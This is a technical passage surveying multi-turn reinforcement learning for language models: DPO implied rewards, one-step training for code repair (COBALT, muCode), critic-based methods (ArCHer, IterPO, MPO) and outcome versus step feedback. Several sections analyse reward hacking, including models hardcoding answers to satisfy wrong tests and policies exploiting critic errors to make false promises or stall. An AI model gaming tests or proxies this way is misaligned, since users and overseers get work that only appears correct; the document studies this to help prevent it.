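A DPO policy's implied reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio. Rafailov and colleagues prove that in the token-level MDP this form can represent any reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model, without changing any preference. The implied reward for a complete reply differs from the learned reward only by $V(s_1)$, which depends on the prompt alone, so the two are equivalent and DPO adds no new source of error to the proxy. Designers only need to check whether the learned reward agrees with the true one.

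Rafailov and colleagues inspected the implied reward of a DPO model by altering a summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job from entry level to management. The implied reward was low on the wrong words and changed little elsewhere, although the model had trained only on comparisons between complete summaries.

With random replies, the implied reward for a conversation also differs from the learned reward by the amount of luck. If training found the exact best policy, this difference would not change any comparison between policies. The average luck is zero whatever the assistant writes, so each policy would have the same average return under both rewards, apart from $V(s_1)$. The rewards would differ only for individual conversations.

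But DPO does not find that policy, because its loss fits the result of each conversation without the luck term. In the example with safe and risky openings, a reward model that learned the scores 1, 0 and 6 would rank the risky opening higher on average, while the reward implied by DPO ranks the safe opening higher. The learned and implied rewards are therefore a hackable pair, even if the learned reward is perfect. Inspecting the log-ratios could also mislead designers, since a message may score well because the customers who replied to it happened to be calm.

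REFUEL and multi-turn reinforcement learning with a reward model avoid this second source of error to the extent that they estimate future rewards accurately. MTPO has no fixed reward to compare with the true one, because it rewards the policy according to its probability of beating the current version of itself, which changes during training.

Even when future rewards are estimated accurately, the learned reward is still a proxy for what users want. In Gao and colleagues' test with fixed questions, the reward model gave REFUEL an average score of 0.87 on one dataset, compared with 0.93 for a model trained only on the last turn. GPT-4 preferred REFUEL's conversations, with a win rate of 79.6% compared with 70.4% for the other model. If GPT-4's judgement is closer to what users want, a developer who chose between the two models by reward would have picked the worse one.

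## Code repair with test feedback: where one-step training still works

When a language model repairs a program, it submits a draft, receives a test that the draft fails, and writes another draft. The next state depends on the model's action, as in a conversation with a customer. But a bad draft does little lasting harm, because the model can discard it and start again. This makes it possible to train a model for several rounds of repair while scoring only one program at a time.

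### Training on one repair at a time

*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses programming-competition problems. The model writes a complete program for each problem. The environment runs it on a few public tests and a larger set of hidden ones, then shows the model one public test that the program failed. The reward depends on the hidden tests.

COBALT generates multi-turn attempts only once, whereas ordinary multi-turn reinforcement learning would have the model work through every turn again after each update. A reference model makes 16 attempts at each problem, with at most three turns per attempt. Chen and colleagues keep attempts that contain at least one correct program, drop problems that the model always solves on the first turn, and choose up to four attempts with varied rewards for each problem. They then cut each attempt at every turn to get partial histories that contain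 the problem alone, the problem with one draft and its feedback, and so on.

Training treats each partial history as a prompt in a contextual bandit. The model writes 16 versions of the next program, the tests score them, and GRPO updates the model using those scores. The reward for each program does not include anything that would happen in later turns.

Chen and colleagues give a program a reward of 1 for passing every test, 0.2 for passing at least half, and 0 or −0.1 below that. They chose this scheme because, in early trials, rewarding the share of tests passed taught models to keep producing partly correct programs. They also add a small term for improving on the best earlier draft and a small bonus for a valid format, but subtract 0.9 if the format is invalid. The improvement term subtracts the earlier draft's score, which is fixed for a given partial history. This offset therefore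 depends only on the context and, apart from the effect of a cap on the total reward, does not change which program training favours.

### When a bad draft costs little

The justification for ignoring later turns comes from Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, who call code repair one-step recoverable. Write $V^*$ and $Q^*$ for the value function and Q-function of the best possible policy. The advantage of an action,

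$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s),$$

is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. If each turn's reward lies between 0 and 1, a task is one-step recoverable when $-1\le A^*(s,a)\le 0$ for every state and action. A single mistake then costs at most one turn's reward, however many turns remain. (This is the version that Chen and colleagues use. Jain and colleagues write only $A^*\le 1$, which every task satisfies, since no action beats the best one.)

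Both papers argue that code repair qualifies because the problem alone determines whether a program is correct, so earlier drafts don't matter. They conclude that

$$A^*(s,a)=\tilde r(s,a)-\max_{a'}\tilde r(s,a').$$

With the later turns included, the advantage is

$$A^*(s,a)=\tilde r(s,a)+\mathbb E[V^*(s')\mid s,a]-\max_{a'}\Big(\tilde r(s,a')+\mathbb E[V^*(s')\mid s,a']\Big).$$

The short formula follows only if the expected value of the next state $s'$ is the same for every action, so that this value cancels. That assumption is plausible when the agent can rewrite the whole program, but false when it has sent an email or deleted a file.

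Suppose an agent has five turns, each worth up to 1 point. On the first turn, it can choose a quick fix that passes 60% of the tests or a careful one that passes 50%. In the reversible task, both fixes are drafts the agent can discard. In the irreversible task, the agent works directly on the shop's system, and the quick fix deletes the only copy of the order records, so no later program can pass any test.

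| | Reversible task | Irreversible task |
|---|---|---|
| Quick fix: reward now | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Quick fix: best reward from the next four turns | 4 | 0 |
| Careful fix: reward now | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Careful fix: best reward from the next four turns | 4 | 4 |
| Total for quick fix | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| Total for careful fix | 4.5 | 4.5 |

One-step training chooses the quick fix in both tasks. This choice is right in the first task but loses 3.9 points in the second, where the quick fix has an advantage of 0 under the short formula and a true advantage of −3.9. The loss occurs because the next state depends on the action. It grows with the horizon and would reach 18.9 with 20 turns.

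A task can have this problem and still meet the definition of one-step recoverability. If the agent can earn at most 1 point in total, for example from a single check at the end, no mistake can lose it more than 1 point, so even a task where the agent can delete the records meets the definition. One-step training needs the stronger condition that the choice of action doesn't change the value of what follows.

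Jain and colleagues' own task does not quite meet that condition, because their episodes end as soon as a program passes the public tests. A program that fails either the public or the hidden tests earns nothing, but only after a public-test failure can the best policy still write a correct program on the next turn. COBALT lets the model keep revising after it passes all the public tests.

The argument is also about the best possible policy, which could write the correct program without any feedback. A real model learns from its failures, and some drafts fail in more informative ways than others. One-step training gives a draft no credit for the information it produces. Chen and colleagues concede that a real model may not recover in one step if the history contains too little information, misleading feedback or a basic misunderstanding of the problem.

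### What the two guarantees prove

Jain and colleagues use recoverability to justify muCode, a method that trains a model to repair code by imitation. The current model gets up to three turns to solve each problem, and a second network, the verifier, learns to score a program using only the problem and the program. For each problem, muCode finds the highest-scoring program collected so far and trains the model to write it from every partial history. Then it repeats the process.

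They prove that after $N$ rounds at least one of the trained policies satisfies

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\le O\big(H(\varepsilon+g_N)\big).$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the expert that the model imitates, $\varepsilon$ is the imitation error of the best policy the network can represent, and $g_N$ is the average regret, the extra error from learning over $N$ rounds. Without recoverability, the worst case grows with $\varepsilon H^2$. An imitator that goes wrong on 1% of turns averages about 0.2 mistakes in 20 turns. If each mistake lowers the score by at most 1 point, the imitator loses up to about 0.2 points, but if each mistake could ruin all 20 turns, the imitator could lose up to 4.

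The bound compares the model with its expert, so it is less useful when the expert is weak. In practice, muCode's expert is the program that the verifier scores highest, and that program may be wrong.

COBALT's guarantee is different. Let $J$ be the average reward per turn when the trained policy writes the whole history, and $J_{\text{step}}$ the average when the reference policy writes the history and the trained policy writes only the next program:

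$$J(\pi)=\frac1H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{s_t\sim d_t^{\pi}}\,\mathbb E_{a_t\sim\pi}\big[\tilde r(s_t,a_t)\big],\qquad J_{\text{step}}(\pi)=\frac1H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{s_t\sim d_t^{\text{ref}}}\,\mathbb E_{a_t\sim\pi}\big[\tilde r(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

$d_t$ is the distribution of histories at turn $t$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $\eta$ in every state, Chen and colleagues prove that

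$$|J(\pi)-J_{\text{step}}(\pi)|\le\sqrt2\,(H+1)\sqrt\eta.$$

Choosing the policy that maximises $J_{\text{step}}$ instead of $J$ therefore reduces $J$ by at most twice this amount, which is of order $H\sqrt\eta$. The bound grows with $H$ because small changes accumulate over turns.

The proof never uses recoverability. It would apply equally to an agent that deletes files, because the KL limit keeps every allowed policy close to the reference policy. A step in the same proof shows that the reference policy falls short of the best allowed policy by at most $\sqrt2\,H\sqrt\eta$, less than half of COBALT's bound. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect one-step training to do better than no training.

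The theorem also does not fit the experiments exactly. It assumes that the histories occur as often as the reference policy produces them, but the filtering changes those frequencies. Some of the trained models also learned from histories that a different model had written. Chen and colleagues report a KL loss below 0.0005 throughout training, which would give a loss of at most 0.25 for three turns. But the reported KL loss is an average, while the theorem requires a limit in every state. The case for COBALT therefore rests on the reversibility of code repair and on the test results.

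### Results on new problems

Chen and colleagues trained two open reasoning models with 8 billion parameters. The main test used 175 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new problems so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. They measured Pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, after eight rounds of revision.

| Model | Before training | Single-turn reinforcement learning | COBALT |
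|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | 22.7% | 27.7% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 32.3% | 34.7% | 38.5% |

COBALT improved the original models by 9.0 and 6.2 percentage points. It beat single-turn reinforcement learning, a fairer comparison, by 4.0 and 3.8 points. The confidence intervals for these gains exclude zero, but they don't account for variation between training runs.

Most of COBALT's benefit appears in revisions. When Chen and colleagues applied it to the Qwen3 model that had already had single-turn training, the model's first programs improved by only 1.0 point, from 29.8% to 30.8%, while its gain from eight revisions rose from 4.9 to 7.2 points. The training histories had at most three turns, and the model improved only slightly beyond that. It scored 36.0% after one revision, 37.4% after three and 38.0% after eight.

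COBALT helped least on problems where the reference model rarely or almost always succeeded. On a separate set of problems, the gain was 5.8 points where fewer than a quarter of the reference model's attempts ever reached a correct program, 27.4 points where between a quarter and half did, and 5.1 points where more than three quarters did. Chen and colleagues call this share of successful attempts "recoverability", but it measures how hard a problem is for the model, so the comparison doesn't test tasks with irreversible actions.

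For comparison with full multi-turn training, they cite *Beyond Binary*, in which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B over four turns with GRPO and with their own method, VeRPO. VeRPO also rewards each program for the individual tests it passes, giving more weight to difficult tests. After three revisions, GRPO scored 30.5% on LiveCodeBench, VeRPO 33.1% and COBALT 34.9%. COBALT's first programs had scored lowest, at 26.8%, compared with 28.4% for GRPO and 29.1% for VeRPO.

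These results suggest that one-step training can compete with full multi-turn training on this kind of task, but they don't show that it is better. Chen and colleagues warn that the training data and settings differed, and the test problems seem to have differed too. Wang and colleagues describe their LiveCodeBench problems as running from May 2023 to April 2025, while COBALT's test covers only January to April 2025. One-step training may take less compute, at an estimated 16.9 seconds per training example on four GPUs against 26.7 seconds on eight for VeRPO, although this leaves out the compute used to collect COBALT's histories.

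VeRPO makes a similar assumption about later turns. Its reward for individual tests gives no credit across turns, because Wang and colleagues reason that each turn produces a complete program that the tests can judge directly. They also found that a model rewarded only for the raw share of tests passed scored 29.6% on LiveCodeBench, below one trained using GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward. They attribute this to easy tests outnumbering hard ones, which leads training to favour programs that pass more easy tests.

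The evidence from muCode is more mixed. Jain and colleagues compared it with training on the model's own successful multi-turn attempts, using an 8-billion-parameter model. With one program per turn, muCode scored 62.3% on one set of Python problems, and the other method scored 57.7%. On a second set, muCode scored 57.9%, the other method 59.8%, and the untrained model 60.4%. When the public tests and the verifier were used to choose among five programs per turn, the two methods scored within about a point of each other. The training set had only 374 problems, so these results are weak evidence either way.

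### When the tests are wrong

Code repair is a favourable case partly because test feedback is normally reliable. Chen and colleagues examined the effect of unreliable feedback by swapping the answers to two public tests in each of 184 problems. The two answers always differed, and the other tests stayed correct. The models could not edit the tests (a later section covers agents that can).

Once a program is correct, it can fail only tests that are wrong, so any failure reported on the next turn is misleading. Chen and colleagues call the resulting mistakes in-context reward hacking, in which the model follows faulty feedback away from the intended task during use, without any change to its weights. In one example, a wrong test counted 0 as prime, and a model added a line that returned "True" for 0.

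| Model | First program | After eight revisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3 8B with single-turn training and COBALT | 47.0% | 41.4% |
| The same, with wrong tests added to training | 47.7% | 50.5% |
| R1-Distill 8B with single-turn training and COBALT | 40.3% | 35.3% |
| The same, with wrong tests added to training | 42.5% | 40.3% |

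GPT-5's accuracy went up and down. The model often changed a correct program to satisfy a wrong test, then changed the program back when a correct test failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered less often.

Chen and colleagues counted revisions that newly passed a wrong test while still passing all the correct public ones. Single-turn training followed by COBALT raised the count from 229 to 855 for Qwen3 and from 61 to 196 for R1-Distill. A model that writes better programs has more chances to make such revisions, but Qwen3's initial accuracy rose by only about a fifth while its count nearly quadrupled. In about half of the 855 cases, Qwen3 wrote the wrong answer into the program. For most of the other models, the most common failure was starting to solve a different problem.

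One likely reason is that the feedback in COBALT's normal training data is correct, so the model is rewarded for following it. To counter this, Chen and colleagues took stored partial histories, ran the last program in each on tests with swapped answers, and replaced the original feedback with the results. This required no new model outputs. The hidden tests stayed correct, so a model could earn the full reward only by not following the incorrect feedback.

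After this training, the count fell from 855 to 85 for Qwen3 and from 196 to 119 for R1-Distill. Qwen3's accuracy now rose over eight revisions, while R1-Distill's rose at first but ended below its starting point. On ordinary LiveCodeBench problems, Qwen3 lost only about half a point and R1-Distill gained about one. But training and testing used the same kind of swapped answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the models would resist other faulty feedback.

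One-step training can therefore teach a model to handle misleading histories if designers put them in the data. It won't produce those histories by itself, because COBALT's training doesn't include what happens after the next program.

### Putting the future into the reward

One-step training can work in some irreversible tasks if the immediate reward already reflects later consequences. In *Training Task Reasoning LLM Agents for Multi-turn Task Planning*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in a simulated kitchen, where an agent has to prepare burgers in up to 23 steps. They collect successful plans from a larger model and keep the shortest ones. They then train the agent on single steps from those plans and reward it for choosing the same action as the larger model.

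In the earlier example, an expert who knew about the order records would choose the careful fix. Rewarding the agent for matching that choice would teach it to avoid the deletion, even though it never saw the consequences. The expert has already done the planning, so this training doesn't require a task where mistakes do little harm.

The theory requires predictable transitions and a single shortest plan. Let $P_t(s)$ be the probability of finishing in the fewest possible turns from state $s$ at turn $t$. Hu and colleagues prove that

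$$P_t^{\pi}(s)\ge P_t^{\text{ref}}(s)-4\delta\,(H^*-t),$$

where $H^*$ is the length of the expert's plan and $\delta$ limits how differently a policy can act in a new state and in the matching training state. The bound guarantees only that training does not make the agent much worse, and it weakens quickly. With $\delta=0.01$ and 23 turns remaining, the allowed fall is 92 percentage points.

In tests on ten new kitchen layouts, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning completed 73% of burgers, 70% of cheeseburgers and 30% of double cheeseburgers. Before reinforcement learning, when it had only learned to copy a 70-billion-parameter model's plans, it completed 30%, 57% and 13%. The larger model completed 53%, 73% and 20%.

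When Hu and colleagues replaced the actions in half of the training states with worse ones, success on the burger task fell from 73% to 50%. Those plans still ended in a finished burger, so the experiment did not include mistakes the agent could never undo. The method also gives the agent no examples of what to do after it leaves the expert's path, whereas COBALT's histories consist largely of failed drafts.

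## Hierarchical training with a value estimate for each turn

Training on one turn at a time fails when a message has consequences that its immediate reward leaves out. Developers can account for those consequences without an expert's plan by training a second network, called a critic, to estimate how well the rest of the conversation will go after each message. They then train the model to write messages that the critic rates highly. The critic evaluates complete turns, while the model still learns token by token within each turn.

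### How ArCHer works

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) is designed to avoid two problems with earlier methods. If every token counts as an action, training has to propagate a reward at the end of a conversation back through a very long chain of actions. One such method took more than ten days to converge on one of the paper's tasks. Treating each message as an action shortens the chain, but standard methods then have to search an enormous number of possible messages for the best one.

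ArCHer repeats four steps:

1. The current model interacts with the environment. The trainer stores each turn as a history $s$, a message $a$, a reward $r$ and the next history $s'$, and keeps the turns that earlier versions of the model produced.
2. A Q-network learns to predict $r+\gamma V(s')$ from $s$ and $a$, by minimising the squared error.
3. A V-network learns the average Q-value of new messages that the current model writes for the stored histories.
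4. The model writes more messages for those histories. Training raises or lowers the probability of every token in a message in proportion to $Q(s,a)-V(s)$.

The last step doesn't need a customer or website, because it uses the Q-network's estimate in place of the rest of the conversation. As in REFUEL, the squared error averages out lucky and unlucky replies, but ArCHer doesn't have to restart conversations from the same point.

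Zhou and colleagues prove upper bounds on the error in estimating $Q-V$. The bound for a token-level critic is $\gamma\sqrt L$ times the bound for a turn-level one, where $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in a message. With $\gamma=0.95$ and $L=64$, the factor is 7.6. The actual errors could differ by much less.

In the experiments, a GPT-2 model with about 100 million parameters played Twenty Questions, losing a point for each question until it guessed a hidden word. ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000 samples to reach an average score just above −17, while PPO, a standard method that discards old data, needed more than 100,000. ArCHer also beat the other methods on three of the four remaining tasks, including a simulated shop, and matched the best of them on a simple detective game. These results are medians of three training runs on small models.

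### Why improving each turn improves the whole conversation

Jiang and colleagues simplify this scheme with IterPO, which doesn't need a simulated user for training. A company deploys its current model and logs a batch of complete conversations. The target for each message is the discounted reward from the rest of the conversation. The company fits a Q-function to these targets, just as it would fit a reward model to scores for single replies. It then runs ordinary single-turn GRPO with the Q-function as the reward, deploys the new model, and logs the next batch.

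The justification comes from the performance-difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. Let $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$ be the advantage of a message over what the old policy $\pi$ achieves on average from the same history. For any new policy $\pi'$,

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\pi'}\big[A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves this version for a fixed number of turns. Over any conversation, the terms $r_t+V^\pi(s_{t+1})-V^\pi(s_t)$ add up to the return minus $V^\pi(s_1)$, because the intermediate values cancel. Given the history and the message, $r_t+V^\pi(s_{t+1})$ averages to $Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)$ whichever policy wrote the message, because the customer responds to both policies in the same way. Each term therefore averages to the advantage. Both policies face the same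 opening prompts, so $V^\pi(s_1)$ averages to $J(\pi)$.

In the two-turn kettle example, the assistant that asked for the order number half the time had a value of 0.76, and asking had a Q-value of 0.92. If the assistant switches to always asking, its first message has an advantage of 0.16 and its second has an average advantage of zero. The lemma gives a new return of 0.92, which is correct.

Jiang and colleagues use the lemma to prove that if the new policy's messages have at least as high an average $Q^\pi$ as the old policy's at every history, then the new policy's return is at least as high. This follows because the condition makes every term in the lemma's sum zero or positive.

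This restores much of the one-step model. For a fixed history and an exact Q-function, choosing a message is a contextual bandit whose reward is $Q^\pi$. An offset in the estimates that depends only on the history is harmless again, because GRPO compares messages written for the same history. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty also applies, with $Q^\pi$ in place of the reward. The task doesn't have to be one-step recoverable. If a quick fix deletes the shop's order records, its Q-value already includes the lost points.

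However, the lemma averages over the histories that the new policy reaches. The improvement therefore has to hold on those histories, including ones that the old policy rarely produced and the critic was rarely trained on.

Jiang and colleagues tested IterPO on six negotiation tasks, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on both sides. Each of the four rounds used 400 conversations. The table gives average discounted returns on new scenarios, with $\gamma=0.9$. The single-turn version ignores everything after the current turn.

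| Task | Before training | Single-turn GRPO | ArCHer | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling on Craigslist | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Project alliance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

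IterPO had the highest return on every task except camping supplies, where it did slightly worse than single-turn GRPO. On Craigslist it beat single-turn GRPO by only 0.01, so estimating future return added little there. The comparison with ArCHer is not fully direct, because Jiang and colleagues used its offline variant, which suits logged batches.

The discount rewards quick agreement, and the trained models agreed in fewer turns. But their final deals also improved on all six tasks. In the job and item-division tasks, the models changed their behavior in ways that bring no reward on the same turn. They revealed their private values less often, made more use of what the other side had told them, and gave way on issues that were worth less to them.

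### The cost of errors in the critic

In practice, developers have only an estimate $\hat Q$. Suppose every estimate is within $e$ of the truth, and the new policy's messages look at least as good as the old policy's under $\hat Q$. Then at any history,

$$\mathbb E_{\pi'}[Q^\pi]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{\pi'}[\hat Q]-e\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{\pi}[\hat Q]-e\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{\pi}[Q^\pi]-2e.$$

The critic may overestimate the new messages by $e$ and underestimate the old ones by $e$, so each turn can lose up to $2e$. By the performance-difference lemma, the total loss over $H$ turns is at most $2He$. With $e=0.05$ and 20 turns, this bound is 2, which is uninformative when returns lie between 0 and 1 because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway. Jiang and colleagues prove a discounted version with $2e/(1-\gamma)$ in place of $2He$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and the same error, that bound is still 1.

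The loss can be this large. Suppose an assistant starts with a score of 1 and loses 0.1 for each promise the shop can't keep. The old policy makes no such promises. If the critic's estimates are 0.05 too low for honest messages and 0.05 too high for false promises, the two look equally good. A new policy that makes a false promise on every turn then satisfies the condition above, but the effects of these small errors add up over ten turns and reduce its return from 1 to 0.

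Developers can reduce the risk by changing the policy only slightly before they refit the critic. Ren and colleagues prove a bound for this case. Let $\alpha$ be the largest total variation distance between the two policies at any history, meaning that the probability of any set of messages changes by at most $\alpha$. For returns between 0 and 1, the true improvement is at least the estimated improvement minus

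$$2H(H-1)\alpha^2+2H\alpha e.$$

The first term accounts for the new policy reaching different histories, and the second for critic errors. An error that shifts the estimates for all messages at the same history equally cancels, so $e$ only has to cover errors that differ between those messages. With 20 turns, $e=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the two terms are 0.076 and 0.02, so the bound can guarantee an improvement if the estimated gain is large enough. With $\alpha=0.1$, the first term alone is 7.6.

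Refitting is also necessary because $Q^\pi$ predicts what happens if the old policy continues the conversation. In the earlier example of the broken order, guessing which order the customer means works 60% of the time, and 80% of customers answer if the assistant asks. If the old policy gives the right refund only 60% of the time after the customer answers, asking succeeds 48% of the time, and the critic correctly rates it below guessing.

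If training then eliminates asking, the next batch contains no order numbers, so the model can't learn to read them and the critic can't learn that asking has become worthwhile. If the model still asks occasionally, both can improve, and a later round can switch to asking. Jiang and colleagues recognise that narrow data is a problem and suggest collecting some conversations with a more varied policy. Those conversations would then come from a different policy than the one they want to evaluate, so estimation would be more complicated.

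A learned Q-function is itself a proxy, and the offline experiments in *ArCHer* suggest that optimising a policy too hard against it can make the policy worse. In these experiments, the policy couldn't collect new conversations to correct the Q-function. On Twenty Questions, a policy that only imitated the stored games scored −16.8. A policy trained directly against the Q-function scored −20, the score for using all twenty questions without finding the word. A method that kept the policy close to the stored data scored −14.1.

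Zhou and colleagues explain that a policy trained this way tends to choose messages the data don't cover, where the critic's estimates are often far too high. This is the same mechanism as ordinary reward hacking, even though the game's reward was correct. In the online version, new conversations can expose these overestimates. ArCHer also trains two critics and uses the lower estimate.

### One score for the conversation or one for each turn

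Many training methods avoid a critic by using one score for the whole trajectory. Jiang and colleagues cite RAGEN, a 2025 study of reasoning agents, as an example of training on whole trajectories. They contrast this approach with efforts to assign credit to single turns, such as *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Reward Design* (2025).

With a single score, a good question early in a failed conversation gets the same blame as the mistake that caused the failure. This doesn't bias training, because the effects of the other turns average out over many conversations, but it adds noise. The return minus $V^\pi(s_1)$ is the sum of every turn's advantage and luck, by the same cancellation that proves the lemma. If 20 turns contribute equally and independently, the whole score has 20 times the variance of one turn's contribution. Training would then need roughly 20 times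 as many conversations to estimate a message's effect with the same precision.

A critic reduces this noise but introduces its own errors, which the policy can exploit. Trajectory-level training avoids this problem because it has no critic, but the policy can still exploit a faulty reward.

Multiscale Policy Optimization (MPO) combines turn-level and token-level credit. Ren and colleagues analyzed a critic's predictions over 2,048 trajectories from a search agent. In the median trajectory, differences between turns accounted for 89.5% of the variation in those predictions. This makes sense, since a search result usually provides more information about whether the agent will succeed than another word of its query does.

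MPO first gives each turn a score based on how much the critic's prediction changes from the start of that turn to the start of the next. On the last turn, the actual reward replaces the next prediction. The method adds the changes from later turns, multiplying by 0.8 for each turn of distance. It then adjusts the score for each token:

$$A_{t,i}=A_t^{\text{turn}}+\kappa\big(A_{t,i}^{\text{local}}-\overline{A}_t^{\text{local}}\big).$$

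$A^{\text{local}}$ comes from changes in the critic's prediction within the turn, and $\overline A^{\text{local}}$ is its average over the turn's tokens. Subtracting that average keeps the mean token score equal to the turn's score.

MPO also changes how training reuses data. After an update, the stored messages come from an older policy, so training weights them by the ratio of their new probability to their old one. Most methods use a separate ratio for each token, while MPO uses one ratio for the whole turn. Ren and colleagues prove that separate token ratios add a penalty to the improvement bound. For 20 turns of 500 tokens, with an exact critic and a limit of $\Delta$ on the KL divergence per turn, the penalty is $380\Delta$ with turn ratios and $10{,}360\Delta$ with token ratios. These are worst-case penalties, so they don't predict how much worse token ratios will do in practice.

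The following table gives success rates on three search benchmarks for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.8% | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| GRPO (one score per trajectory) | 39.3% | 33.9% | 8.5% |
| PPO (token-level critic) | 40.9% | 31.7% | 7.2% |
| MPO without token adjustments ($\kappa=0$) | 41.8% | 34.2% | 7.9% |
| MPO with token ratios | 45.7% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
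| Full MPO ($\kappa=1$) | 48.1% | 39.5% | 9.9% |

Turn-level scores alone did slightly better than one score per trajectory on two benchmarks and worse on the third. Most of MPO's advantage over GRPO appeared once MPO also distinguished between tokens. Critics made a larger difference on automation tasks with up to 50 steps, where GRPO succeeded 4.3% of the time, PPO 11.7% and MPO 13.3%. Ren and colleagues ran each ablation setting once and reported the best checkpoint from each run, so the smaller differences could easily be noise.

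They also construct an example in which the critic's errors within a turn reverse the direction of training. A message has four tokens, and only the first involves a choice. One option leads to a reward of 0.55 and the other to 0.45. The critic is right at the start of the turn, but after the first token it predicts 0.35 for the better option and 0.65 for the worse one. A standard token-level method with a decay of 0.8 gives the better option a score of −0.048. Shifting 10 percentage points of probability to the worse option raises the training objective by about 0.0095 but lowers the true return by 0.01. The turn-level score is correct, at +0.05, because it uses only the prediction at the start of the turn and the final reward.

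This is a good argument for turn-level credit, but not for the full method. With $\kappa=1$ and the within-turn decay of 0.95 that Ren and colleagues used in their experiments, the formula above gives the first token of the better message a score of about −0.077, so MPO would also train the model towards the worse option. The token adjustments that helped most in the experiments also reintroduce the critic's within-turn errors into training.

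### Whether final outcomes are enough feedback

Critics such as IterPO's learn from final results. Developers could instead pay people to judge every step, or write rewards for intermediate steps by hand (a later section on search agents gives an example). Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) asked in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* whether step feedback has a fundamental statistical advantage when training uses a fixed set of recorded trajectories.

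They consider a learner that sees only each trajectory's total reward. It fits a reward $\hat r(s,a)$ for individual steps, choosing the one whose sums best match those totals. With $n$ trajectories, the error in the estimated return of a policy $\pi$ is at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. $\mathcal R$ is the set of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. $C$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ visits a state and takes an action there and how often the recorded policy does. Methods that learn from step rewards also depend on $C$, so Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome feedback is no harder to learn from, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the horizon.

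This is surprising because errors on different steps can cancel. The fitted reward might be 0.3 too high for an opening and 0.3 too low for what follows, and still give the right total. But suppose many openings lead to the same state, and many continuations follow from it. The totals can then be right only if the error is nearly the same for every opening, because no continuation could cancel errors that differed. An error shared by all the openings doesn't change which one is best.

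The argument depends on different trajectories passing through the same states. When the state is the full text, only one route leads to each state, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that $C$ then becomes essentially a ratio between the probabilities of whole trajectories. Like the similar ratio in REFUEL's guarantee, it can grow exponentially with the number of turns, and the amount of data required grows with it. For language models, the result is therefore useful mainly when a compact state, such as the contents of a database, includes everything that matters for later rewards.

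Step feedback can also be far more informative when good behaviour is missing from the data. Suppose an agent has to enter a secret code of 20 binary digits. On the first turn it earns 1/40 for each correct digit. On the second it earns 1/40 for each wrong digit, or 0.5 if the whole code was right. The total is therefore 0.5 for every wrong code and 1 for the right one. An agent that sees both rewards can find the code in about 20 attempts by changing one digit at a time, while one that sees only the totals needs about half a million guesses on average.

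This is consistent with the theorem. Random guessing produces the right code about once in a million attempts, so $C$ is about a million and the bound guarantees very little. Outcome feedback is enough when the recorded trajectories cover what a good policy would do, but an agent that still has to discover good behaviour may need step feedback.

Jia and colleagues also study step rewards calculated by letting some policy $\mu$ finish the task from each step and recording the outcome. They prove that the advantage $A^\mu$ is a valid step reward for any $\mu$, even a poor one. By the performance-difference lemma, the expected sum of $A^\mu$ over a trajectory from $\pi$ is $J(\pi)-J(\mu)$. Since $J(\mu)$ is fixed, the policy that maximises this expected sum also maximises the true return $J(\pi)$.

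$Q^\mu$ can provably fail as a step reward. For example, suppose an assistant can solve a ticket immediately for a reward of 1, or stall for a turn and then solve it with probability 0.8. Solving immediately has a Q-value of 1. Stalling has a Q-value of 0.8, and so does the attempt on the next turn. If training adds up the Q-values from each turn, stalling earns 1.6, so the assistant learns to stall.

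$Q^\mu$ and $A^\mu$ differ by $V^\mu(s)$, which depends only on the context. This offset is harmless until training sums step rewards over a trajectory. ArCHer and IterPO avoid this problem because they compare messages at a fixed history and never add Q-values across turns.

### Hackability with a critic

None of these four papers proves a theorem about hackable pairs for hierarchical policies. But Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues concerns the set of available policies, and a critic changes only how training searches that set. If a proxy and the true reward were a hackable pair before, they are still a hackable pair after adding a critic.

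An accurate critic can make reward hacking more likely. In the earlier refund example, an assistant trained on separate turns could not exploit the proxy's offset in the follow-up state. But if half of customers write back and the critic learns the proxy return perfectly, the offset raises the first-turn Q-value of continuing above that of closing the ticket, so the assistant learns to continue.

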